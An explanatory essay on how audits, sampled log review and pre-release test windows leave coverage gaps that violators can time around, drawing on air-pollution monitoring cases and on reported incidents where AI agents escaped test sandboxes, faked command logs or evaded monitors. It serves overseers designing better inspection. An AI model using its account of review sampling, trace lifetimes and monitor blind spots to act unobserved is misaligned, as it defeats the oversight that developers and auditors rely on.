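# Acting between checks: how audits, sampled monitoring and test windows are timed around, and how to inspect so that timing does not pay

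## What it takes to act between checks

Most supervision is intermittent. An inspector, auditor or tester observes a company or machine part of the time and infers what it does the rest of the time. This leaves an opening for anyone who can do the risky thing when nobody is looking. Tonawanda Coke, a plant near Buffalo, New York, vented gas containing toxic benzene through a pressure relief valve it had not reported to regulators. The Associated Press (2014) reported that a jury convicted the plant's environmental manager of obstruction for telling an employee to make sure the valve did not open while a federal inspector was on site.

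A check is any occasion on which an overseer looks, such as an audit, an inspection, a log review or a test. The overseer is whoever carries out or orders the checks, and the inspected party is the company, person or AI system being checked. A coverage gap is time or activity that the overseer doesn't see in any check and can't reconstruct in a later one. A night shift that no inspector visits is therefore still covered if a sealed recorder runs throughout and someone later reads the recording.

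An evaluation window is the limited period in which evaluators test a model or product, usually just before release. A snapshot is a measurement from a single date that the overseer treats as typical of the whole period. If the manager's instruction at Tonawanda worked, the inspector's snapshot showed a plant that did not vent.

Overseers leave gaps between checks mostly because checking costs money. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) reports federal estimates from 1993 that a site monitoring particles in American air cost about $21,000 a year if it ran one day in six and $41,000 if it ran every day. Daily monitoring would have given six times the coverage for about twice the money, but roughly 600 sites still ran one day in six.

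### Where gaps open

The most familiar gap is between audits. A restaurant that expects the health inspector every March can scrub the kitchen in February and let it get dirty again in April. An AI developer whose outside auditor comes each January could run an internal deployment with loosened safeguards from February to November and shut it down before the next visit. The size of the gap depends on the look-back, the past period that a check can reconstruct from records. If the auditor can read a full year of logs, the only gaps left are whatever the logs are missing.

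A gap can also consist of unchecked activity rather than unchecked time. An employer that examines every expense claim above $100 and none below it may check claims every day, but claims for $99 still go through unexamined. Developers who run AI agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks with software tools) have the same problem when reviewers read only some of the sessions. If the share they read, called the sampling rate, is 2 percent, 98 of every 100 sessions go unread. An agent can target those sessions only if something distinguishes them beforehand, such as their length or the time of day.

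There may be no further check after testing ends. A builder can install a handrail to pass inspection, then remove it after getting the occupancy permit. Evaluators who test an AI model in the weeks before release are in the building inspector's position. The developer may later connect the model to new tools, let it run for longer or train it further, and the test results then no longer describe the product in use. This gap is easy to miss on a schedule that lists only the checks, because no later check marks its end.

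### Four conditions

A gap is only an opportunity. For timing to pay, four things have to hold together:

1. The inspected party knows the schedule of checks or can guess it.
2. The action is movable, meaning that the party can bring it forward or put it off at little cost.
3. The traces of the action fade before the next check. The period in which an overseer could still find evidence is the trace lifetime.
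4. The gain from the action exceeds the cost of moving it.

Oxbow Calcining's plant in Port Arthur, Texas, suggests how these can come together without scheduled checks. The plant heats petroleum coke in four large kilns and gives off sulfur dioxide. *Any Way the Wind Blows*, an investigation by Sadasivam and Aldern for the news outlet Grist, reports that the state's air monitor ran continuously but caught the plume only when the wind blew toward it. Oxbow negotiated access to the monitor's readings at five-minute intervals and added wind data. Its software then emailed staff when the wind blew in a 30-degree band over the monitor and the readings passed a threshold. Staff could turn a kiln off the same day, and the gas dispersed. The alternative was to install scrubbers, which remove sulfur dioxide, but Oxbow had earlier estimated that they would cost more than $50 million.

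In operating data from June 2018 to June 2019, the two journalists found that wind toward the monitor predicted kiln shutdowns, and that the plant did not change its operations when the wind blew elsewhere. Oxbow calls the analysis "flawed." It says 75 earlier changes, between January 2017 and June 2018, were experiments aimed at compliance, and arbitrators ruled in its favor against a former contractor that had accused the company of gaming the monitor. Experiments on how a plume disperses would also track the wind to some degree, so the main evidence of gaming is the data from the year after the experiments. That evidence depends on the reporters' interpretation and is not a legal finding.

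Timing around checks works only when all four conditions hold. Knowledge of the schedule often looks like the easiest one to remove. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) used to post the dates on which its part-time air monitors would run in the coming year. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the EPA’s Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025) found dirtier air near some sites on unmonitored days and recommended restricting the calendar to the monitoring agencies and their laboratories. The EPA agreed. This may be only half a remedy while the monitors run on a regular six-day cycle, because anyone who learns one date can work out the rest. Choosing the dates at random would prevent that.

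Whether work can be shifted to unmonitored times depends on the process. A plant already running at full capacity has no room to do this. Makers of wood products often run below capacity, and Zou found that a concentration of them in a county strongly predicted a large difference between monitored and unmonitored days. An overseer can usefully compare how long an action takes with the time between checks. A three-month training run cannot fit between monthly visits, but a command that copies a file fits between almost any two checks.

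Keeping records longer can close a gap between checks without extra visits. A yearly audit of a system that deletes its logs after 90 days leaves about 275 days uncovered; if the operator has to keep the logs for 13 months, the same audit covers the whole year. At Port Arthur the sulfur dioxide was gone, but a spreadsheet of wind, monitor readings and kiln status at five-minute intervals survived and became public through the contractor's lawsuit. If the state had routinely collected kiln records, the wind direction would have mattered much less.

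The overseer's remaining options are to reduce the gain from moving an activity or to make moving it harder or more expensive. Oxbow has since told the state that it will install pollution controls on two of its four kilns by April 2027, according to the Investigative Reporting Workshop, and a kiln with working controls has less to gain from a well-timed shutdown. The same outlet reports that the state set the plant's emission limits so high that the company could shut the new equipment down and still meet them. The company could therefore time its use of the controls as well.

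### The deterrence condition

Let p be the chance that the overseer detects a violation, F what detection costs the violator, and g the gain from violating. The threat of detection deters a violation when

pF > g.

The condition above follows from a simple inspection game in Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang (2013), *Inspection and crime prevention*. Someone who complies earns a legal income r. Someone who violates earns an extra l, but forfeits it and pays a fine f if an inspector comes (probability q) and the inspection succeeds (probability λ). The violator's expected income is r + (1 − λq)l − λqf, which is below r exactly when λq(l + f) > l. This is the condition above, with p = λq, F = l + f and g = l.

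F includes the forfeited gain, so if a violator keeps the gain after detection, F is only the fine. p is the chance of detection, so if inspections miss half of the violations they look for, p is half the chance of inspection. In the simplest example that Kolokoltsov and colleagues give, a violator gains 2 if nobody inspects and loses 1 if somebody does. F is therefore 3, and inspections deter violations once the probability of inspection exceeds two thirds.

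The formula uses a single p, but for an inspected party that knows the schedule, p varies from day to day. Suppose that a violation gains 1 a day, the penalty for detection is 10, and a monitor that never misses a violation runs one day in six. If the party cannot tell which day, p is one sixth and pF is about 1.7, which exceeds the gain and deters the violation. If the party knows the day, p is one on that day and zero on the other five, so it can violate on those five without risk, even though the average chance of detection per day is still one sixth. Raising the penalty to 1,000 would not deter those violations, because p is still zero on the days they occur. Monitoring every second day would raise the average to one half but secure compliance only on the monitored days.

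If the overseer can look back through records and has some chance of reconstructing an unmonitored day, p for that day is above zero. With the numbers above, a p greater than one in ten is enough to deter a violation. Moving the violation also reduces the party's gain by some amount m. A party that shifts a violation to a given day can then expect g − m − pF, where p is the value for that day. In a true coverage gap p is zero, so this becomes g − m, which gives the fourth condition.

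Tonawanda Coke looks like a case of a tiny p. The district's federal prosecutor said remedial measures would have cost a small fraction of the company's profits, so g was modest. F turned out to be large. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Tonawanda Coke and Manager Sentenced for Violating the Clean Air Act*, the court ordered a $12.5 million penalty and $12.2 million in community service payments, and sentenced the manager to a year in prison. Presumably the people involved did not expect these penalties.

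An overseer sometimes deters more by announcing its schedule than by hiding it. The economist Edward Lazear worked through the case of police and speeding drivers (Lazear (2004), in *Speeding, Tax Fraud, and Teaching to the Test*). If police are few and the fine is low, secrecy spreads enforcement so thinly that the expected fine, pF, stays below the gain from speeding, g, on every road, and drivers speed everywhere. Announcing where the police are at least stops speeding on those roads. Secrecy deters more speeding when police are plentiful or the fine is high relative to the benefit of speeding.

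The condition also assumes that a party weighs average gains against average losses, but real managers may be bolder, more timid or badly informed. Kolokoltsov and colleagues relax this assumption in an evolutionary version of the game, in which people copy whoever seems to be doing better instead of calculating. Exploiting a profitable gap could then spread through an industry by imitation alone.

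### Three things that resemble timing

Timing means choosing when to act based on when checks happen. Overseers easily confuse it with test recognition, in which the inspected party identifies a test from its content or conditions, whenever it happens. Volkswagen and its subsidiaries sold about 590,000 diesel vehicles in the United States with software that detected an emissions test and turned the full emissions controls on only during the test, according to the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. In normal driving, the cars emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the standard. Surprise test dates would not have prevented this, because the software would have recognized the test on any day. To counter test recognition, the overseer has to make the test resemble ordinary use or measure ordinary use itself.

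Falsification changes the record of an action without changing when the action happens. In a 2022 federal indictment, prosecutors alleged that the now-closed Erie Coke plant tampered with measurements on its heating systems for about four years. Checking a false record more often only produces more false readings, so the usual remedy is a second measurement that the inspected party does not control. Real cases mix these categories. The Tonawanda plant omitted the valve from its reports all year, but the order to keep it shut applied only to the visit.

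Someone who controls the monitor can also change when the check happens and leave the action as it is. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, study what they call strategic shutdowns of pollution monitors. The EPA Office of Inspector General warns of the same opportunity, because state and local agencies run the monitors and could suffer if their area fails the standard.

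Honest variation is the hardest to separate from timing, because the figures can look identical. A factory that closes on Sundays pollutes less that day, so an inspector who always comes on a Sunday will find it cleaner than usual even if nobody planned it. Use of an AI model may vary in the same way with school terms or the working week. The Inspector General's staff were careful to write that their results did not indicate malicious behavior at any specific site. Moving the check dates separates the two, because only timing follows the new dates. An overseer has reason to correct the schedule in either case, since a snapshot from an unrepresentative day misleads whatever the cause, but only timing supports an accusation.

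### Who does the timing

An overseer may face an operator that times its actions, an AI system that does so, or both. The operator is a company, or people inside it, who know when checks happen and what the action is worth, and who decide when to take it. They usually need help from other people, who can become witnesses. The Tonawanda manager had to instruct an employee. The main operator at Oxbow's plant in Enid, Oklahoma, told Sadasivam and Aldern that an engineer would call during his night shifts, wanting the plant shut down. An investigator can interview such people, and fines and prison terms give them reasons to be careful.

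For an AI system to act between checks, the model's own behavior would have to vary with its chance of review. Such a system might infer the schedule from timestamps, from the presence or absence of a logging tool, or from documents in its training data that describe how reviewers work. Delaying an action could take it almost no effort, since an agent that works through thousands of sessions can leave a step for a later one. The system cannot be fined. The closest equivalents to F are retraining, shutdown and loss of access, and whether any of these affects its behavior depends on how training shaped it. So pF > g may be a poor guide to deterring an AI system, even though p still measures the overseer's chance of catching it. The system would not have to calculate anything, because training that corrects only the sessions reviewers read would not correct a habit of acting differently in the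 others. Experiments are needed to find out how much of this current systems can do.

Outside auditors inspect an AI developer, which in turn oversees its own models. A developer that reads its agents' logs closely only in the weeks before an audit is timing its good conduct for the auditor and leaving its agents unwatched for the rest of the year.

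## Finding what a schedule leaves uncovered

An overseer can find most coverage gaps on paper, before asking whether anyone uses them. The closest official guidance concerns computer logs. Scarfone and Souppaya (2023), in *Cybersecurity Log Management Planning Guide*, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), advise organizations to update their inventories of logs, define the state they want, document the gaps and their root causes, and plan how to close them. According to NIST's *Log Management*, the agency is still addressing public comments on the draft. The same sequence works for a schedule of checks:

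1. List every check, and every activity that ought to have one.
2. For each check, note what the overseer can see, how far back the records go and who knows the date beforehand.
3. Lay the checks on a calendar with one row per activity. Shade the days of each check and the days within its look-back.
4. Mark what no check can reach, and why.
5. Rank the gaps by the harm possible in them.

Listing the activities matters because an activity nobody thought of never gets a row. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes such a case at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, whose first Risk Report, published in February 2026, "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface." Anthropic later reviewed the contractor chats and found no clearly concerning misuse, but concluded that other gaps of this kind were now more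 likely. An overseer can guard against such omissions by building the list from records the safety team did not write, such as the accounts billed for computing.

The calendar needs exact dates, which published assessments often leave out. The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* from METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, gives its assessment window as 16 February to 16 March, so an overseer can shade those days and leave April blank.

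Gaps should be ranked by the harm they could allow, because the most dangerous one may be small. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI put the share of traffic outside its monitoring at under 0.1 percent. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a cybersecurity test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's monitors of model reasoning missed this because they did not run on those tests. Models attempting cyberattacks should rank near the top even if they make up very little of the traffic.

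### How long a trace lasts

The size of a gap depends on how long traces last as well as on when checks happen. Suppose an overseer checks every T days, an action leaves a trace for t days, with t less than T, and a check finds any trace that still exists.

Suppose checks come every T days and an action leaves a trace for t days, where t is less than T. A party that ignores the schedule acts at a random point between two checks. The overseer finds the trace only if the action fell within the last t days before a check, so the chance of discovery is t/T. A party that knows the schedule avoids discovery by acting just after a check, because the trace disappears before the next one.

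With a yearly check and a 90-day trace, the first party faces a 25 percent chance of discovery and the second faces none. Doubling the trace to 180 days raises the first party's chance to 49 percent but leaves the second's at zero. It does shorten the second party's safe period from 275 days a year to 185, which may be enough to stop an action that takes seven months. For quick actions, the second party's chance of discovery stays at zero until t reaches T. An overseer who can't extend the trace can shorten the interval instead. With 90-day traces, quarterly checks would leave only a day or two uncovered each quarter.

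There is no standard period for keeping logs. Scarfone and Souppaya deliberately leave such details out of their draft, and NIST asked reviewers whether to add guidance on retention periods. A workable minimum is the interval between checks, plus some slack in case a check comes late.

Privacy concerns favor keeping data for less time. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that the company introduced 30-day retention with its Claude Fable 5 model because it needs stored data to connect suspicious activity across time and accounts. Many enterprise customers, especially in regulated industries, found it difficult to use a model on those terms. Thirty days may be enough for software that scans traffic continuously, but for a yearly auditor t/T would be only 8 percent. One compromise is to keep a small part of the data longer. Anthropic's support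 page describes automatic deletion after 30 days, except for data that its safety systems have flagged or that the law requires it to keep. How far back an auditor can look then depends on how well the flagging works.

### When kept records close a gap

An operator can keep a log long after the action it records. In January 2026 an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained unauthorized access to outside systems during a cybersecurity test that should have had no internet connection. Anthropic discovered this in August from stored transcripts. If the company had deleted its transcripts after 90 days, the evidence would have been gone by early May.

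The records have to be complete, and the January incident also shows how some can be missed. Anthropic had scanned roughly 141,000 transcripts in July, but the automated search behind the scan missed a set of transcripts with internet access. The company noticed them only while gathering material for METR, then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further incident of similar or worse severity.

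Other records may never have existed. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, investigated the Hugging Face attack and estimated that about 10 percent of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts. Charnock and colleagues attribute the loss to runs that ended early and to resets of the containers (isolated environments) in which the agents ran.

An overseer of AI agents can't find what is missing from the surviving transcripts by reading more of them. Financial auditors have the same problem, and *AS 2315*, the sampling standard of the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, recommends drawing the sample from a source that includes the omitted items. An auditor looking for unrecorded sales, for example, can start from shipping documents. The overseer could start from network traffic or computing bills, pick some bursts of activity and ask for the matching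 transcripts. If the operator can't produce one, the overseer should ordinarily count that as a failure, as the standard does when an auditor testing a company's controls can't examine a selected item.

Records also need protection from alteration by the company or the agent. During the Hugging Face attack, some agents learned to fake the record of their commands. Charnock and colleagues report that these techniques affected about 7 percent of the transcripts the investigators reviewed. Promptly copying logs to storage that nobody can edit protects them from later changes, but detecting an entry that was false from the start requires a second record that the agent cannot reach.

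Finally, someone has to read the records, and people often wrongly assume that stored logs get read. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three break-ins, the earliest in April. The company generally stored evaluation transcripts, but it began its review only on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, and had identified all three incidents by the next day. The Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, wrote to Anthropic that nothing in the company's account suggested its own systems would ever have caught them. Anthropic acknowledged that it and its testing partner could have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly. An overseer should therefore ask how many records the operator has read, who or what read them, and how soon.

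Software can do much of this reading, but it can be expensive. In the search of 481 million transcripts, a first pass flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access and sent them to Claude for closer review. METR and Redwood Research's AI-assisted analysis at OpenAI covered far less, roughly 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries, and cost about $400,000. Automated readers also make mistakes. When Anthropic tested some of its newer monitors on the old incidents, they missed the one involving Claude Mythos 5 because the model's stated reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the environment was simulated.

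### What a sample can catch

When there are too many sessions to read, reviewers take a sample. If they pick a share s at random, each bad session escapes with probability 1 − s. If there are k bad sessions, all of them escape with probability (1 − s)^k, so the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − s)^k.

| Bad sessions (k) | 2% reviewed | 10% reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 10% |
| 10 | 18% | 65% |
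| 35 | 51% | 97% |
| 149 | 95% | over 99.9% |

A 2 percent sample therefore protects decently against a habit but very poorly against a single act. The three incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July came from six runs among 141,006. If the company had read a random 2 percent of all the runs, it would have had about an 11 percent chance of opening at least one of the six.

The formula also holds only if reviewers recognize every bad session they read. If they recognize only half, s effectively falls to 1 percent, and the chance of catching at least one of 35 bad sessions drops to 30 percent. An agent could be even harder to catch if it spread a harmful task over many sessions that each look innocent when read alone.

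Auditors often accept small samples because they want to know how common a fault is. In one example from the PCAOB standard, the auditor can tolerate faults in up to 5 percent of items and finds none in a sample of 60. The standard treats this as acceptable evidence that the true rate is below 5 percent. If 5 percent of the items were faulty, a random sample of 60 would include at least one of them 95 percent of the time. But for acts that do serious harm the first time, an overseer needs to know whether they happened at all. Finding nothing wrong in 60 sessions out of a million is almost no evidence about whether the model's weights, the files that contain the trained model, were copied in one of the others.

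Severe acts therefore call for targeted review as well. Under the standard, auditors should individually examine any item for which they cannot justify the risk of sampling. With AI agents, such items might be all sessions that access the weights, use production passwords or change the monitoring software. But an agent or employee who learns the targeting rule can stay just outside it, like the employee who claims $99. Randomly sampling everything else keeps some chance of catching them. Anthropic used both methods on the contractor chats. After setting aside its own teams' chats and deliberate attempts to provoke misuse, it had 62 high-risk transcripts left. According to The Next Web, staff read all 62, plus 30 of the deliberate attempts chosen at random.

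How reviewers choose the sample matters as much as its size. The standard requires that every item have a chance of selection, ideally from the entire period under audit. If reviewers instead read every session from one known half-hour a day, they still cover about 2 percent of the day, but anyone who avoids that half-hour can run any number of bad sessions with no chance of discovery.

Keeping the half-hour secret and changing it at random helps only partly. A single act again has a 2 percent chance of being caught. But if 35 bad sessions all run within a few minutes of each other, reviewers will probably see all or none of them, so the chance of catching any stays near 2 percent instead of rising to 51 percent. Reviewers can avoid this by drawing individual sessions from the whole day. If they draw them after the sessions have ended, nobody can know during a session whether reviewers will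 read it.

### A worked example

Suppose an AI developer has outside testers examine each model for three weeks before release. Auditors come for five days every March, the company keeps its logs for 90 days, and its staff review a random 2 percent of agent sessions. The yearly audit is realistic. Charnock and colleagues note that an Illinois law, SB 315, requires large frontier developers to commission an independent compliance audit every year. This year's audit runs from 10 to 14 March, and the company releases a model on 1 September.

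| Check | What the overseer can see | Look-back | Who knows the timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit, 10–14 March | Staff, documents and stored logs | 90 days | The whole company |
| Test, 11–31 August | The new model under test conditions | None | The developer and the testers |
| Session review, all year | The 2% of sessions in the sample | Up to 90 days | Nobody, if the draw is random and secret |

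When the auditors arrive on 10 March, the oldest surviving log dates from 10 December. They can therefore see logs for 95 of the year's 365 days: the 90 before their visit and the five of the visit itself. They should copy the logs on the first morning, because the company's system deletes the oldest day of logs each night. The system deletes the logs from the other 270 days, 15 March to 9 December, before any auditor arrives.

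The August test does not shorten that gap, because it measures only how the new model behaves in the testers' environment, not what the company's other agents did that month. The session review does continue during the gap, but an agent that copies the weights in a single session in July has only a 2 percent chance of being caught.

The company could still truthfully report that it has a pre-release test, an annual audit and year-round review. It is a mistake to count checks instead of the time they cover. The first two outside assessments inside frontier AI companies lasted three weeks at Anthropic and six days at OpenAI. Both found things that outsiders could hardly have found otherwise, but neither could provide evidence about the rest of the year.

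The harms that would be worst to miss rank first, however long the gap. Agents with access to the weights belong at the top, because copying them takes minutes and the company can't undo it. A chatbot that answers billing questions and has no other tools may go unwatched for just as long, 270 days, and still belong near the bottom.

Longer retention changes the picture as follows:

| Logs kept for | Days the auditors can reach | Days they cannot |
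|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 35 | 330 |
| 90 days | 95 | 270 |
| 180 days | 185 | 180 |
| 13 months | 365 | 0 |

Thirteen months of logs cover the whole gap between two audits held "each March", even if the first is early in the month and the second is late. For example, an audit on 1 to 5 March one year and another on 27 to 31 March the next leave 386 days between them. Twelve months would be enough if the audit always fell on the same dates.

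The auditors still have only five days. If the developer runs 1,000 agent sessions a day and the auditors can read 500 in a visit, they read about one in 190 of the available sessions under 90-day retention, and one in 730 when the logs go back a full year. An agent that acts in April could now be caught, but a purely random reading is very unlikely to catch it. The larger benefit is that the auditors can now search the past year for every session that opened the weights and read all of those, if the logs record that access. A company that finds 13 months of full logs too expensive or too intrusive could keep them only for agents with dangerous access and delete the rest after 90 days.

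### Changes after the last check

The overseer can also shade too much of the calendar. If the developer connects the new model to a payment system on 20 October, the shading from the August test should stop on that date. When the auditors arrive in March, the 90-day logs will have no record of the first 51 days after the change.

Financial auditors give an opinion on a company's financial controls as of a specific date, but they may test some of those controls earlier in the year. A control that worked in June may have changed by December, so the auditors have to consider what further evidence they need for the remaining months. The Center for Audit Quality (2019), an American auditing organization, calls this follow-up work a "roll-forward".

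An overseer of AI systems can borrow the idea by asking for a dated list of changes to the model, permissions and monitoring since the last check. Changes to monitoring are easy to forget because they leave the model the same. In its assessment at Anthropic, METR found that changing a single setting could make an agent's traffic look as if it came from outside Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and so escape monitoring. Charnock and colleagues warn that findings about monitoring can go out of date quickly because companies keep changing these systems. The overseer should also compare the list with software and permission records, since the company may leave out a change it considers minor.

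## Testing records for signs of timing: the evidence from air monitoring

An overseer who has mapped the gaps in a schedule still doesn't know whether anyone uses them. The checks can't show this, because they record nothing about the time in between. The overseer needs an independent measure that covers both checked and unchecked time, such as a factory's electricity use. If that measure looks worse in unchecked time, someone may be timing their actions around the checks, but the two kinds of time may also differ for innocent reasons, and ruling those out is most of the work.

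Air monitoring records in the United States are unusually well suited to testing for signs of timing, because many monitors have run only on fixed days and satellites pass over them whether they are running or not.

### The one-day-in-six schedule

The EPA sets limits on particulate matter (particles and droplets small enough to float in air), and state and local agencies run the monitors, the part-time ones on the dates in the EPA's published calendar. Zou used satellite data for 2001 to 2013 to compare monitored with unmonitored days around 1,193 sites that ran one day in six. The satellite measures haze by how much sunlight the particles block, in squares of 10 by 10 kilometers. In simplified form, the comparison is

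log(haze) = β × Off + controls + error,

where Off is 1 on unmonitored days and 0 on monitored days. β is then roughly the proportion by which unmonitored days are dirtier. The controls allow for differences between sites, years, months, weekdays and weather.

Zou estimated β at 0.016, meaning the air was 1.6 percent dirtier on unmonitored days, with a margin of error of about 0.8 percentage points. Haze stayed level over the five unmonitored days and dipped on the sixth. The gap is small, about the usual difference between weekdays and weekends, but it is an average over 13 years that includes many places with little reason to hide anything.

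The satellite is a crude substitute for a monitor. It passes once a day at about 10:30 a.m., measures the whole column of air instead of the air people breathe, and can't measure haze under clouds. These flaws add noise, but they are unlikely to create a false gap, because none of them repeats every six days. An inaccurate independent measure can still be useful if its errors don't follow the schedule.

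### Ruling out innocent causes

Very little in nature or business runs on a six-day cycle. A six-day monitoring schedule falls on each weekday once every 42 days, so a factory that closes on Sundays is closed on one in seven monitored days, the same share as for unmonitored days. Weather and season should average out too, and adding the controls barely changed Zou's estimate.

Zou then looked at places where timing offered no advantage. Daily monitors have no scheduled days off to exploit, and Zou found no gap around them. That result is weak on its own, because its margin of error included a gap of 1.6 percent. A better comparison used more than 800 monitors for hazardous air pollutants. Most of these follow the same six-day calendar, but no legal limit applies to their readings. Zou found no gap there either.

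The most convincing comparison looks at the same places before and after agencies retired their monitors. This happened at 490 of the one-in-six sites. Because the sampling calendar applied nationwide, Zou knew which days a retired monitor would have run. The gap around these sites was 2.1 percent before retirement and about zero afterwards. Local industry and weather presumably did not change on the day a monitor closed, so they can't easily explain the change. However, agencies choose which monitors to retire, and pollution had been rising around these sites beforehand. Zou therefore compared them with other one-in-six sites in the same states, where pollution had been rising in the same way, and found that the gap there persisted.

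After a monitor closed, pollution rose by slightly more than 2 percent on the days it would have run and changed little on other days. Polluters had apparently been cutting back on monitored days without making up for it later. The unmonitored days therefore show the normal level of pollution, and the official record, which covers only monitored days, understates it.

Incentives matter as well. The gap exceeded 7 percent when a county's fine particles had averaged more than 15 micrograms per cubic meter, then the annual limit, in the previous month, and there was no gap when its recent air had been far cleaner than the limit. The gap tracked pollution only in the month just past, which a local official would have known about at the time. If dirty counties simply had more variable air, the gap should also have tracked pollution in later months.

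### Who was watching the calendar

The satellite data don't show who cut back. The EPA judges whole counties by these monitors, so a single factory gains little by cleaning up alone. Factories also don't usually have last month's readings, whereas local governments do, and local governments share the consequences when a county fails. Zou therefore looked at the public warnings that local governments control, which ask people to drive less and save energy when bad air is forecast.

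From 2004 to 2013, warnings were 10 percent more likely to begin on a monitored day than on an unmonitored one. The air was slightly cleaner on monitored days, so air quality doesn't explain the difference. Officials have some discretion over warnings, which they issued across a wide range of forecasts. At least some officials appear to have taken the monitoring calendar into account.

The warnings can't account for the gap, though. A warning began on only about 1 percent of days, and was about 0.1 percentage points more likely on monitored days. Even if every warning cut pollution by a tenth, the extra ones would lower the average for monitored days by only about 0.01 percent. Other people must have been responsible for most of the 1.6 percent. Zou suggests that local governments may also coordinate with industry, but has no direct evidence of this.

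### The Inspector General's study

The EPA Office of Inspector General made a similar comparison in September 2025, covering days when monitors were on and off at 1,187 sites from 2014 to 2020. Its staff used published daily estimates of fine particles for each square kilometer rather than raw satellite readings. The estimates combine satellite data, weather and readings from ground monitors.

| Schedule | Zou, 2001–2013 | Inspector General, 2014–2020 |
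|---|---|---|
| Daily | No gap found | About 4% dirtier when off |
| One day in three | Under 0.3%, not significant | About 9% dirtier when off |
| One day in six | 1.6% dirtier when off | Inconclusive |

Both studies found that some monitors miss dirty air, but they differ on which ones. Part of the difference may come from how the sites were sorted. The Inspector General's staff classified each site by the monitor that sampled most often, so none of their one-in-three sites also had a daily monitor. Zou's one-in-three group could include sites with a daily monitor, which removes the reason to time pollution around the one-in-three schedule. In a further analysis, Zou did find a significant gap at one-in-three sites far from any daily monitor.

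The Inspector General's method is also weaker, as the office largely acknowledges in its appendix. Its regressions did not control for season or weather, and its staff did not remove wildfires, which can produce very high readings that the EPA leaves out when it judges compliance. The estimates also came from a model that used readings from ground monitors, so their errors may differ between days when a monitor ran and days when it did not. Zou's satellite data did not have this problem. The 4 and 9 percent figures therefore suggest a problem but do not reliably measure its size.

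The 4 percent at daily sites also can't be a response to the calendar, because a daily monitor has no scheduled days off. It is "off" only when it breaks down, undergoes maintenance or loses its data for some other reason.

### How many flags would chance produce?

The Inspector General's staff tested each of 877 sites separately, using data for 2016 to 2020, because a national average can't show which sites an overseer should visit. They ran the test twice for the 155 sites that had changed schedule, for a total of 1,032 tests.

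At the usual 5 percent threshold, about 52 of the 1,032 tests would show a significant difference by luck even if no site had a real one. The staff therefore used the Bonferroni method, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. This keeps the chance of even one false flag to at most 5 percent, provided there are no real differences and the tests work as intended. They flagged 173 sites as dirtier when monitoring was off, so luck alone is not a plausible explanation.

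False flags can have causes other than chance. A useful check is to count the results that show monitors shutting down more often when the air is clean, since nobody has a reason to hide clean air.

| Sites | Tested | Dirtier when off | Dirtier when on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily | 609 | 22 | 24 |
| Intermittent | 423 | 151 | 17 |

Of the flagged daily sites, 22 were dirtier when the monitor was off and 24 were dirtier when it was on. Something other than hiding must have produced the 24, and it could have produced the 22 as well. One likely cause is that both outages and bad air can last for days. The staff's test treats each day as a separate draw, so a single long outage during a smoky week can look like strong evidence. With the looser 5 percent threshold, 71 daily sites were dirtier when off and 43 were dirtier when on, compared with about 15 of each expected by chance. That leans toward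 missed pollution, but much of the pattern has some other cause, since missed pollution can't explain the 43.

The results from the intermittent sites are much harder to explain innocently, with about nine flags in the suspicious direction for every one in the other. Their unmonitored days are spread evenly through the year, so a smoky week affects monitored and unmonitored days alike. The main innocent explanation left is a bias in the modeled estimates that follows the monitoring schedule. An overseer could test for this by checking, as Zou did, whether the gap grows as an area approaches the legal limit. The Inspector General suggests in an appendix that future models include closeness to the limit.

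Some results look too large for timing to explain. At one California site with intermittent monitoring, the estimates averaged 13.49 micrograms higher when the monitor was off. That difference exceeds the annual limit of 9 micrograms that the EPA adopted in 2024. It's hard to imagine local factories and drivers cutting back that much every third day, so an investigator should look for smoke or a data error first.

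### Sites that would change legal status

A small gap matters most where the recorded average is just below the limit. Suppose a monitor that runs one day in three records an average of 8.7 micrograms, and the air is 0.6 micrograms dirtier on the days the monitor is off. The true average is then 8.7 + (2/3 × 0.6) = 9.1 micrograms. The area is recorded as meeting the limit but would fail if the monitor ran every day.

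After accounting for the gap, the Inspector General's staff found 31 sites that would switch from passing to failing the 2024 limit. These sites make up 18 percent of the 173 flagged and 3.5 percent of the 877 tested. Eight of the 31 are daily sites, where the flags are less reliable, so 23 is a more cautious count. When an area wrongly passes, its factories avoid stricter permits and emission controls, and residents breathe air dirtier than the law allows.

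The study contains no accusations of cheating against particular sites, but the EPA disputed even its statistical findings, saying that its own analyses did not support them. The EPA did not share those analyses with the Inspector General. Industry representatives had told the agency that following the monitors' schedule would not be worth a plant operator's money. This may be true of most plants, but Zou's results suggest that exceptions are most likely in counties close to the limit, and a claim about the whole industry is little evidence about plants there.

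### When the monitoring agency chooses the day off

State and local agencies both run the monitors and forecast air quality, so they can schedule measurements around high pollution instead of changing when the pollution occurs. Failing a federal air standard can be expensive. A 2017 study for the San Antonio area estimated that it could cost the area up to $36.2 billion. Federal rules typically let a monitor miss up to 25% of its scheduled days each quarter, and the EPA leaves the missing days out of the average. An agency that expects three high-pollution days could schedule monitor maintenance for those days.

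Testing for this requires a record of what the agency expected. Mu and colleagues used the agencies' pollution alerts as that record and checked whether monitors stopped recording around them. They began with a monitor on the roof of a firehouse in Jersey City, New Jersey. In September 2013, officials closed lanes leading to the George Washington Bridge as political retribution, causing days of traffic jams in an affair known as Bridgegate. The monitor stopped recording for 13 days around that time, its longest outage in about a decade. The EPA blamed an equipment malfunction.

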